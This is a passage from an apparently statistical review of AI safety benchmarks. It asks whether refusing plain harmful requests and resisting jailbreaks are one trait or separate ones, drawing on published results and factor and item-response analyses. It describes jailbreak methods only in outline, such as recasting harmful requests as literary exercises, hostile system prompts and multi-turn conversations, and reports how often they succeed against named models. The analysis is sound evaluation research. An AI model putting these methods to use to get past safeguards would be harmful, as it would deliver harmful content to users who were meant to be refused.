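| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 54.8 | 21.7 |

The ordinary correlation between the columns is 0.79 and the rank correlation is 0.90. A single trait would produce just this sort of result.

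The ordinary correlation depends heavily on the weakest models. Removing DeepSeek-7B-Chat lowers it to 0.64. Removing Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think as well raises it to 0.98, because that model had a far lower default score than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but did better under attack. Among the top four models, whose default scores are nearly tied, the correlation is 0.63. With all eight models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96.

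The eight models are also less varied than they look, because they come from only four developers. Two of them are other models in the table run in a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Both scored lower in this mode than in their ordinary mode, by default and under attack. The lower scores are consistent with reasoning weakening either one underlying trait or two separate ones.

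Even this fairly stable order can change with the system prompt. With a short prompt describing the model as a safe and harmless assistant, Qwen3-8B's score under attack rose from 75.6% to 98.8%, which moved it from fourth to first among the five models tested. With a different prompt, which described safe answers as the model's task, Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from first to fourth. Companies often write system prompts for the models they deploy, so a ranking made without one may not apply to their products.

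### A panel that didn't

*ForesightSafety Bench*, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners, tested larger and more recent models. It gives scores with and without jailbreaks in three of its test areas. It doesn't report the correlations between the two sets of scores, but its tables contain the data needed to calculate them.

| Test area | Models | Average unsafe by default | Average unsafe under attack | Models safer under attack | Rank correlation |
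|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harmful content | 18 | 1.9% | 10.3% | 3 | 0.30 |
| Science | 13 | 25.0% | 23.8% | 9 | −0.62 |
| Environment | 22 | 2.2% | 12.4% | 5 | 0.01 |

The science result is the most dramatic but the least trustworthy. Eleven of the 13 models had default unsafe rates between 23.3% and 25.7%, so their order means little. Some subjects also had very few questions, and chance could easily produce differences of this size. The geography percentages, for example, move in steps of about 2.9 points, which implies 34 questions.

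The average unsafe rate in science barely changed either, although the rates for individual models changed a lot. Under attack, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, rose from 23.9% to 55.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 24.8% to 1.6%. In pharmacy, Haiku's rate fell from 63.4% to 0.5%. *ForesightSafety Bench* suggests that ordinary scientific questions can fail to trigger a model's safeguards. Adding a jailbreak to the same question may then trigger them. The judge may also have counted ordinary information about drugs as unsafe.

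For basic harmful content, the rank correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The ordinary correlation is much higher, at 0.71, but almost all of it comes from two models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was by far the worst by default (11.7% unsafe) and the worst under attack (45.3%). Leaving it out reduces the correlation to 0.34, and also leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second worst on both tests, reduces it to −0.06. Dropping the models whose two scores agree best is bound to lower the correlation, so −0.06 exaggerates the disagreement. Still, among the other 16 models, the default score would not have helped predict the score under attack.

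Some models change rank between the plain and attack tests by more than chance in the attack scores can explain. Qwen3-Max gave one unsafe response to about 300 plain requests, and Gemini 3 Flash gave ten. Under attack, Qwen3-Max was unsafe 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 1.7%. Nine of Gemini's ten unsafe responses to plain requests concerned privacy or sexual content, which again suggests that developers differ in what they allow.

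Successive versions of one product can be more revealing, because they usually have more in common than models from different companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash had similar default unsafe rates, 4.3% and 3.3%, but under attack their rates were 33.1% and 1.7%. On the log-odds scale, they differ by 0.27 by default and by 3.3 under attack. The true default difference could be larger than the measured one, but it is probably no more than about 1.1. A single trait could therefore produce these results only if attacked requests separated models at least about three times as sharply as plain ones.

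In the same comparison, newer models were not always safer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also did far better under attack than Kimi K2 (0.7% unsafe against 18.0%), but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worse on basic content than Llama 3.3 70B (30.5% against 4.3%). In the environment test, each Llama model gave one unsafe response by default, but Llama 3.3 did worse under attack (32.0% against 20.7%). Anthropic's Claude models changed less under attack, though Claude 3.5 Haiku still rose from 0% unsafe by default to 9.8% under attack in that test.

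In the environment test, the default scores are again close together. The percentages imply 140 plain requests, and 12 of the 22 models gave at most one unsafe response. GPT-4o judged the responses, but it was also one of the models tested and received a perfect score under attack. A correlation of 0.01 from these data could mean that the two traits are unrelated or that the default test hardly distinguishes one model from another.

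### Checking one trait against four scores

There is a way to choose between those explanations. If the default scores were mostly noise, a model's default score on basic content would not predict its default score in the environment test. Seventeen models appear under the same name in both, which gives each of them four scores and the following rank correlations:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
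|---|---|
| Default on basic content, default on environment | 0.76 |
| Under attack on basic content, under attack on environment | 0.79 |
| Default and under attack, both on basic content | 0.33 |
| Default and under attack, both on environment | 0.18 |
| Default on basic content, under attack on environment | 0.30 |
| Default on environment, under attack on basic content | 0.07 |

The default scores correlate across two different subjects, so they can't be mostly noise. The scores under attack also correlate across subjects. But default scores correlate only weakly with scores under attack, even on the same subject. If there were only one trait, and the top two figures reflected how reliably the tests measured it, the other four should be about √(0.76 × 0.79), or 0.77, but they average 0.22.

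A single pair of scores could never have shown this. Under a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so a correlation of 0.30 fits loadings of 0.5 and 0.6 perfectly well. Any one correlation can be explained in this way. Four tests are harder to fit. If one factor accounts for all of them, then splitting the four scores into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations must give the same answer however the split is made, because each answer is the product of all four loadings. The psychologist Charles Spearman used this property early in the twentieth century to test whether a single general ability lay behind different school subjects. Here the three products are:

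- 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.60
- 0.33 × 0.18 = 0.06
- 0.30 × 0.07 = 0.02

Scores correlate much more strongly between tests in the same condition (attack or no attack) than between tests in different conditions. This difference remains when DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which came last on all four tests, is excluded. The two correlations within a condition are then 0.71 and 0.75, and the four between conditions range from −0.12 to 0.20.

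A single trait measured with independent errors therefore explains these models' scores poorly. However, seventeen models from eight developers are too few to show how weak the true connection is, and the result conflicts with that for the eight small models, whose order stayed much the same under attack. The small models may differ mainly in how much safety training they received, which would move both of their scores together. Most of the larger models have had enough training to refuse nearly all plain requests, so the remaining differences in their default scores may mostly reflect differences in policy.

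The mismatch also doesn't show what the second thing being measured is. *ForesightSafety Bench* used five jailbreak methods across its tests. If the same methods appear in both areas, a model vulnerable to one of them would do badly in both, and the correlation of 0.79 could come from a few such weaknesses rather than from general robustness. The correlation could also come from differences in capability.

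## Factor and item-response analyses of safety benchmarks

Four scores for seventeen models can cast doubt on the idea of a single safety trait, but they can't establish what should replace it. Factor analysis and item response theory can show more when researchers have results for many models on thousands of items. In the largest analyses so far, one dimension was not enough to describe how models behave on safety tests. But the extra dimensions don't correspond to the difference between requests with and without an attack, and the benchmarks used in these analyses contain very few attacks.

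### Eight benchmarks, 134 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models, ranging from one billion parameters to about a trillion, on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. Five consist of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB). OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC covers health questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each model answered each item once. For the factor analysis, they kept the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

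They first fitted the two-parameter equation from earlier to each of the eight benchmarks separately, with a difficulty and a discrimination for each item. This gave each model eight estimated trait levels. They then looked for factors that would explain the correlations among these estimates.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Adding a factor always explains more variance, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data. One version kept three factors and another kept two. A standard index of fit passed its usual threshold of 0.95 only with three factors (0.97, against 0.88 with two). The researchers use the three-factor solution but regard "at least two" as the robust result.

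They checked this by fitting versions with one to four dimensions to all the items at once, using four fifths of the models, and calculating how probable each version made the remaining models' responses. From their totals, the geometric mean probability over the roughly 677,000 responses works out to 66.0% with one dimension, 67.4% with two, 68.1% with three and 68.4% with four. The second dimension clearly improves prediction, but not by much for any single response.

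Random noise probably does not explain the extra factors. If one trait lay behind all eight benchmarks, independent errors would lower each benchmark's loading but leave the single-factor pattern intact. Easy tests are a bigger concern, because a ceiling effect produces a curved relationship that can show up as an extra factor. Estimating trait levels reduces this distortion but may not remove it. AdvBench probably has a ceiling effect, since four of the eight small models in the previous section passed at least 99% of its plain requests.

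The models are also less independent than their number suggests. Of the original 192, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from the French developer Mistral.

### Which tests belong together

The three factors group the benchmarks as follows. The last column lists the kind of judge that scored each group.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, with the opposite sign, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
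| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity scorer and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.89. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

AHB, the only one of the five harmful-request benchmarks that disguises its requests, loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The plainly worded requests of AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer load on two other factors. If the main division were between plain and attacked requests, AHB should load separately from the other four. Because the three factors also separate some plain tests from others, default safety itself may not be one trait.

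The factors may reflect only the type of judge, which they follow exactly, as the table shows. AdvBench and Health-ORSC might go together because both depend on matching phrases, regardless of how the models handle harm. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison showed how far a check for refusal phrases can differ from a language model judge. Two benchmarks are too few to rule this explanation out, since anything they share can produce a factor. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model judge would be a simple check. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings rather than validated constructs.

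OR-Bench-Hard loads on the refusal strictness factor with the opposite sign (its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench lie between −0.67 and −0.77), so the factor partly measures how readily a model refuses anything suspicious. A model that refuses readily would do well on both plain and strangely worded harmful requests, even if it understood neither very well. That alone could make AHB load with the plain tests.

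A system prompt can also shift the threshold. In a separate experiment on HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added one that told models they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The median model's estimated trait level rose by 1.69 on the log-odds scale. With that increase, a model that had passed an item of average steepness half the time would pass it about 84% of the time. Whatever the factor measures, the estimated level therefore describes the model together with its system prompt.

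### How much one reworded benchmark can reveal

AHB is the only part of the analysis that resembles a test under attack. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) built it in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* by having a language model rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, as literary or scholarly exercises with the same harmful goal. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% for the original requests to about 55% for the rewritten ones. Rates for the five rewriting styles ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%.

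The judges may account for some of that rise. Three language models, all of which were also among the models tested, voted on each response and were told to mark it unsafe when in doubt. Long interpretive answers probably leave more room for doubt than short refusals do. However, only very poor judges could produce the whole difference.

AHB's requests come from AILuminate rather than HarmBench, so the factor analysis doesn't compare the same requests with and without disguise. At least 196 of the 296 HarmBench items are "standard" requests, which ask for something harmful directly. The shared factor therefore shows that models that refuse more on one set of plain requests also tend to refuse more on a different set of reworded requests.

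There is also a statistical reason why a separate robustness factor could not have appeared. Suppose three plain tests each load 0.9 on default safety, so that they correlate at 0.81 with one another. A fourth test uses attacks, and 49% of its variance comes from default safety (a loading of 0.7) and the other 51% from a completely separate robustness trait. It then correlates at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with each plain test. A single factor reproduces all these correlations perfectly, so the analysis treats the robustness trait as variance specific to the fourth test.

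A second attacked test would reveal a separate robustness factor. If both attacked tests had loadings of 0.7 on default safety and 0.6 on robustness, they would correlate at 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85, whereas a single factor defined by default safety would give a correlation of only 0.49. Explaining the extra 0.36 would require another factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not make this comparison because AHB was the only attacked test in their set.

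AHB also covers only a narrow kind of attack. Galisai and colleagues allowed one text message per attempt, written without knowledge of the target model. They excluded multi-turn attacks, attacks that an optimiser tunes to a particular model, and hostile system prompts. Other attacks can give very different results. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 were unsafe less than 2% of the time in the jailbreak test of basic harmful content in *ForesightSafety Bench*, but 81.0% and 74.1% of the time on AHB's reworded requests. The requests and judges also differed, but a model's AHB score can't be taken as a measure of its resistance to attack in general.

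AHB's results also complicate the idea that rewording requests only makes a safety test harder. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had the largest rise of any company, 72.5 points, which implies an unsafe rate of about 1.6% on the original requests. Anthropic's models had the lowest unsafe rate on reworded requests, 16.7%, after a rise of only 14 points, which implies about 2.7% on the originals. Anthropic therefore did no better than Moonshot on the original requests, though the rates are so low that their order could be chance. For these recent models, results on the original requests are almost no help in predicting which models will withstand rewording, but a panel that includes much weaker models can still show a connection.

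### HarmBench on its own

Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench, analysed alone, also has more than one dimension. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, to look for a trait they call harmful refusal, the tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests. Four of HELM Safety's datasets might measure this trait, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67%.

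The study used 199 standard HarmBench items (direct requests for something harmful), 99 contextual items (harmful requests embedded in a longer scenario), and 100 copyright items (requests for copyrighted text), for a total of 398. Two language models scored the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it full marks.

Stewart and colleagues then hid a fifth of the responses at random and used different statistical models to predict them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the statistical model assigned to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions. Converting each log-loss back to a probability makes the differences easier to judge.

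| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One dimension, equal discrimination | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two dimensions, no labels | 0.287 | 75.1% |
| Standard, contextual and copyright factors | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven factors, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 | 77.5% |

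For comparison, predicting every response from the overall pass rate of 67% would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

The 0.470 for the two-parameter version makes one dimension look worse than it is. This version includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so its best fit to the training data must be at least as good. The reported fit statistics imply that its fit was far worse, so the fitting procedure probably failed to reach a good solution. The three-parameter version, which adds a minimum chance of passing each item, is a fairer comparison. Separate factors still reduced the average log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258 and did better in all five random splits.

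Copyright seems to account for much of this. The standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at 0.451 with the standard factor and 0.603 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, so a model that hasn't memorised the text can't reproduce it even if it doesn't refuse.

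They therefore removed the copyright items and compared a one-dimensional model with one that had separate standard and contextual factors. Separate factors reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability given to the observed outcome rose from 74.6% to 75.7%. The gain appeared in every split. Because the one-dimensional model already allowed each item its own difficulty and discrimination, this is some evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. But the gain is small, and the comparison used the two-parameter equation that had fitted the full set badly. Stewart and colleagues don't claim that the result establishes two distinct traits.

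A contextual item is not a jailbreak, so the standard and contextual factors don't correspond to safety by default and safety under attack. In the detective novel example, a contextual item might supply several chapters and then ask who the murderer is. The extra text makes the question more specific, but it doesn't disguise the question or give the model a reason to ignore its rules. Contextual items also make different requests from standard items, which could explain a difference between the two.

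Stewart and colleagues also matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal level and looked for items that one company's models still passed more often. With models matched on a single HarmBench scale, 13 items showed a larger difference than expected from their simulations. When they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one such item remained. The two companies' models may therefore have different profiles that a single score hides. However, matching on narrower scales can also mask real differences between the companies, and 11 Anthropic models is a small sample.

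### Is the second dimension just general ability?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no general test of knowledge or reasoning, so their factors might partly reflect how capable each model is. Capability might explain why models that do better on TruthfulQA tend to do worse on AHB (a correlation of −0.56). A more capable model may know more true answers and also understand disguised requests better, although several other explanations would fit.

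Ren and colleagues raised the same concern about safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). Including a separate dimension for ability would help distinguish it from safety.

BenchMIRT, a method developed by the research institute Ai2, fits several dimensions to individual questions from safety and reasoning benchmarks together. In *BenchMIRT*, Wiggers describes results for 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Two stable dimensions dominated, and Ai2 identified them as safety and general reasoning.

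In the most relevant result, the harmful jailbreak prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark were more closely associated with safety, while its harmless prompts, which test for excessive refusal, were more closely associated with general reasoning. This counts against the view that jailbreak tests measure only ability. It also fits the idea that a model needs some understanding to recognise that a suspicious-looking request is harmless. But a single safety dimension could still contain two related traits, default safety and robustness to attack, and an analysis dominated by the contrast between safety and reasoning might not separate them.

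Wang and colleagues measured ability directly with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models, ability was almost unrelated to safety under three jailbreak templates (a rank correlation of 0.08). Across a larger panel of 41 models, the correlation was 0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60). On plainly harmful prompts, more capable models refused slightly less often (−0.32), but the correlation was not statistically significant, and every model refused at least 83% of the prompts.

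The company that made a model mattered more than the model's ability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for ability, differences between companies accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak safety ranks. Among the more capable models, jailbreak safety scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, where 1 is safest. Knowledge tests don't measure everything that helps a model decode a disguised request, but these results make it hard to argue that resistance to jailbreaks is just general ability.

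Results from the same panel suggest that plain tests may predict jailbreak safety better when they are harder. The correlation of 0.72 reported earlier is between jailbreak safety and AgentHarm, which gives models harmful multi-step tasks that require tools. AgentHarm's correlation with refusal of the plainly harmful prompts was only 0.24. Nearly every model refused nearly all of those prompts, so scores varied little, and a single trait could produce both correlations. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so some of the variation in its scores may reflect competence.

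Wang and colleagues also looked for common dimensions across three agent-safety scores and the two knowledge tests, using data from 18 models. In the rank-based analysis, the leading dimension explained 40.8% of the variance, an eigenvalue of 2.04. The largest eigenvalue in random data of the same size exceeded 2.18 about one time in twenty, so parallel analysis kept no dimensions. With only 18 models, even a real factor may not stand out from chance, so this result does not show that agent safety has no structure.

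Correlations between safety benchmarks can be misleading when they are based on only a few models. In one study's first seven models, recognising harmless records of agents' actions correlated at −0.64 with avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

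### The missing test

To compare the main explanations directly, researchers would need to give every model every request, both in its plain form and under each attack. They would need several attacks from each of several families, such as role-play, hostile system prompts, misspellings and multi-turn conversations, because a factor shared by only one or two tests is hard to interpret.

Let θ be a model's default safety, *b* the difficulty of a request and *c* the difficulty that an attack adds. Let *a* be how sharply the attack separates models with different levels of default safety. The three explanations then correspond to three equations:

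- One trait: log-odds of a safe response = *a*θ − *b* − *c*
- Default safety and general robustness: log-odds = *a*θ + *g*ρ − *b* − *c*
- Default safety and separate weaknesses: log-odds = *a*θ + *u* − *b* − *c*

Here ρ is a model's general robustness, a single number for all attacks, and *g* is how much a given attack depends on it. The term *u* has a separate value for each combination of model and attack, and its values under different attacks are unrelated. For plain requests, *a* is 1 and the attack terms are zero.

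Two models with θ = 3 both respond safely 95% of the time to a request with *b* = 0. If safety is one trait, an attack with *a* = 1 and *c* = 2 lowers both to 73%. Suppose one model instead falls to 38%. The equation with general robustness can fit this result with *g*ρ = −1.5, and then the model should also do worse than expected under other attacks that depend on ρ. The equation with separate weaknesses can fit it with *u* = −1.5, which has no implications for any other attack.

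Both of the more complicated equations can match that result, but they differ in which hidden responses they can predict:

| Explanation | Predicting hidden requests under an attack already tried on the model | Predicting all of a model's responses to an attack not yet tried on it |
|---|---|---|
| General robustness | Better than one trait | Better than one trait |
| Separate weaknesses | Better than one trait | No better than one trait |

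To predict how a model will respond to an attack not yet tried on it, researchers would estimate the attack's difficulty and its dependence on ρ from other models. They should also hold out a whole family of attacks at a time, not just one template. Stewart and colleagues held out scattered responses, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out whole models. Neither approach would distinguish general robustness from a collection of weaknesses, even with more attacks in the data.

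Variation in safety under attack may well come from both ρ and *u*. Researchers could include both in a fourth equation and estimate how much each contributes. If general robustness accounted for 80% of the variation that default safety left unexplained, a single robustness score would be useful. If it accounted for only 10%, a single score would miss most of that variation, and a separate score for each attack would be better.

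The table should also include hard plain requests, harmless requests in the same disguises, and a separate measure of general ability. Without the hard plain requests, the estimate of θ would be poor, and differences in default safety could show up in ρ. Human raters should label a sample of responses for every attack and for a range of models, because if the automatic judge mislabels one model's answers to one attack, the error will look exactly like a separate weakness.

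Person-fit statistics could then identify the models that don't follow a one-trait pattern. These statistics measure how improbable a model's responses are, given its estimated trait level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested them by making models artificially cautious on only some HarmBench items. The statistics flagged at least 80% of those runs, but also 10% of ordinary models. In the proposed table, the statistics could pick out a model that handles difficult plain requests well but fails attacks that weaker models withstand.

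The test would be feasible, though it would require about 739,000 responses. Each of 80 models would answer 264 requests five times in plain form and five times under each of six attacks. If the models were independent, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between robustness to two attacks would have a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.65.

Many of the responses in the proposed test would be redundant. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses, most of which contribute little to ranking models. Using about ten well-chosen items from each benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Using 50 requests instead of 264 would reduce the proposed test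 to 140,000 responses. Researchers would have to choose requests that separate models well both with and without attacks, because a request that is informative in its plain form may be useless once every model fails its disguised version.

MLCommons may already have much of the data, from the 39 text models in its draft jailbreak benchmark. The models could stay anonymous, because the three equations require only the individual results, the name of the attack, and a consistent label for each model.

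## Whether different attacks agree about which models are robust

The proposed test would measure, among other things, whether models that withstand one kind of attack tend to withstand others, and existing studies already provide some evidence on this. Small models with identical safety training show little sign of such a tendency, because each has its own weaknesses. Commercial models differ much more in how often attacks succeed against them, and several kinds of attack succeed most often against the same models, with some striking exceptions.

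### Similar weaknesses without a consistent ranking

Two models can be vulnerable to much the same attacks even though neither is consistently the weaker. In this invented example, the figures are attack success rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Model Q | 15% | 45% | 92% |

On both models, attack 3 works best and attack 1 works worst, so the two rows correlate at 0.99. But attacks 1 and 3 work better on model Q than on model P, while attack 2 works better on model P. If robustness is general, the attacks should rank the models in the same order. A high correlation between the rows doesn't show that they do.

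### Fixed jailbreak prompts

Chang and colleagues tested 150 models with one billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. Each run produced two of the models, which went through the same safety training with the examples in a different order. The researchers drew 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates across prompts between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. Some of the prompts use templates, which are standard texts that can carry many different requests, so the researchers could also compare how the templates ranked on each model.

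| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Correlation of template rankings |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 0.741 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.713 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation across prompts by 0.173, and new data lowers it by only a further 0.032. The most effective of 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, compared with the 27% already reported for pairs from different runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data order, starting values, and kind of hardware and software. Models from the two repeats correlated at only 0.851. Tiny differences in how processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to make two runs produce different models, so some of a model's weak points arise by chance during training.

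A correlation of 0.811 still indicates a lot of overlap. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model were about 93% as effective on a model from another run. Some attacks are stronger than others, and some requests are easier to get a model to answer.

To remove these shared effects, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with the 91 templates. They estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty on each model, then subtracted both. This leaves the part of a model's response that is specific to each pairing of template and request. These remainders correlated at 0.946 between models from the same run, so they are repeatable, but at only 0.421 between different runs on the same data. They resemble the separate weaknesses, *u*, in the previous section's equations.

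The differences are large enough to change which attack looks worst. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from another run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. If two models have similar overall rates, a reversal usually means the two templates also rank the models differently.

That counts against a general robustness trait, but only among models that had little room to differ in it. Chang and colleagues gave all 150 models the same safety training, and differences in safety training are probably the main reason commercial models differ in robustness. Their design is very good at revealing specific weaknesses but poorly suited to detecting general robustness.

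### How often a model breaks

The 150 models' overall non-refusal rates had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in these rates, though it made little difference to which prompts worked. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%.

The percentages are uncertain, though. The interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second judge, the data accounted for 23% of the variance and the run for 49%. The main judge also counted many refusals as compliance. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, but human labels on a sample implied about 27.8%.

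Changing the safety training had a much larger effect than changing the pretraining data. Chang and colleagues took one pretraining dataset and replaced the safety examples used with it with the same number from other public sources. The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%, although they had expected the new models to be more vulnerable. With two other pretraining datasets, the rate fell from about 52% to 36% for one and 38% for the other.

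The new safety examples also changed which prompts worked, mostly among those from WildJailbreak. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety examples correlated at 0.821 on the template prompts and at only 0.390 on the WildJailbreak prompts. Only the original safety examples included training prompts from WildJailbreak. Safety training can therefore have effects specific to one family of attacks, even when it lowers the overall rate.

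An experiment shows that a model's overall non-refusal rate and its pattern of weaknesses across prompts can change separately. The researchers adjusted an internal quantity that tracks the strength of a model's tendency to refuse. When they shifted it by the same amount on every prompt, the average non-refusal rate ranged from 74% at one extreme to 21% at the other. Between two milder settings, the rate changed by 14 points, but the pattern across prompts stayed almost the same and had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the unedited model.

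For each prompt, they then set this quantity in one model to its value in a model from a different run. The overall rate changed by at most 1.4 points, but the pattern moved about halfway towards the other run's pattern. One mechanism therefore seems to influence both general robustness and specific weaknesses. But finding a shared mechanism inside models wouldn't prove that one score can describe them.

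### Plain requests in the same models

Chang and colleagues also give results on plain harmful requests for twelve of the models, which came from three pretraining runs on one dataset. These models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of plain requests and 46% to 51% of jailbreak prompts. The two rates have a correlation of 0.30. Sampling noise can't explain why the correlation is so weak, because each rate is based on more than 24,000 responses. However, the rates cover a narrow range, and the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.75 even if all twelve models are treated as independent.

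By contrast, how often models fail to refuse plain harmful requests correlates at 0.99 with how often they answer harmless ones. In these models, the default score almost entirely measures how readily a model refuses requests in general, which is a much weaker guide to how it handles jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues also compared refusal rates for six versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2, that differ only in details of their later training. Here a single factor fits well. Across the six versions, the rates for the template prompts and WildJailbreak correlate at 0.98. Both also correlate at 0.86 or more with refusal rates on two sets of mostly plain harmful requests, and at about 0.95 with refusal rates on harmless requests that look harmful. Small changes late in training seem to make a model more or less likely to refuse all these kinds of prompts, including the harmless ones.

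We can't learn how different models compare from six versions of one model, but the six versions illustrate how a developer could be misled. If scores on all its safety tests rise and fall together across several drafts of a model, the developer may conclude that any one of the tests would be enough. The same tests could still rank models with different pretraining in different orders.

### Single messages and conversations

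An attacker who can respond to a refusal has more options than one who sends a fixed prompt. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared the two situations on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 466 attack attempts spread over about 97 conversations. Conley and Chang did the study for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the results.

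The single messages already included impersonation, rewording and hostile system prompts. The lower of a model's two rates is therefore not a default score, and the study compares two kinds of attack. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Attack success, single message | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
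| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Conley and Chang conclude that results from single messages do not reliably predict results from conversations. The ordinary correlation across these nine models is only 0.10. But the other Claude models had low rates on both tests, and adding them makes the two rankings look more alike. Across 13 models (all but GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano), the rank correlation is between 0.51 and 0.64. The exact figure depends on the order of GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, whose single-message rates were too close to rank with confidence.

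Amazon's three Nova models account for most of the disagreement. Without them, the rank correlation for the other ten models is between 0.68 and 0.98, though leaving out the models that fit worst is bound to raise it. All three Nova models did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on single messages but far better in conversations, which a single trait can't easily explain.

The two tests used different requests, which may be part of the explanation. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice produced the most failures among the single messages, while the conversations covered subjects such as murder and attempts to extract hidden prompts. Amazon may allow more profanity or give advice more freely than Google, which would raise its single-message failure rates without making its models easier to manipulate. Cisco also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, which could count against whichever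 models the prompts had already worked on. A fair comparison would put the same requests to every model, both as single messages and in conversations.

The conversation results are less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because attempts within one conversation are related. If all 466 attempts on GPT-5.4 were independent, its rate of 24.68% would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, but the true margin could be as wide as 9 points. A margin that wide would not explain the rise from 2.74%, but it might explain the differences among the Claude models, whose rates in conversations ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%. Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's own evaluation process and did not recheck them.

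In support of the general finding, Conley and Chang cite Singhania and colleagues (2025), who they say found 71% greater vulnerability after five turns than in single-turn tests. That result supports an average rise in vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether the models that are safest in single-turn tests are still the safest after five turns.

Within conversations, attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Average success rates for five strategies ranged from 20.0% to 29.9%, while the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was between 79.5 and 89.3 percentage points under every strategy. Conley and Chang take these wide gaps as a reason to report results by strategy, though a general trait would also produce them. The size of the gaps doesn't show whether the models keep the same order from one strategy to another. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did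 badly under all five strategies, which is consistent with a general weakness, but results for some of the safer models varied more between strategies.

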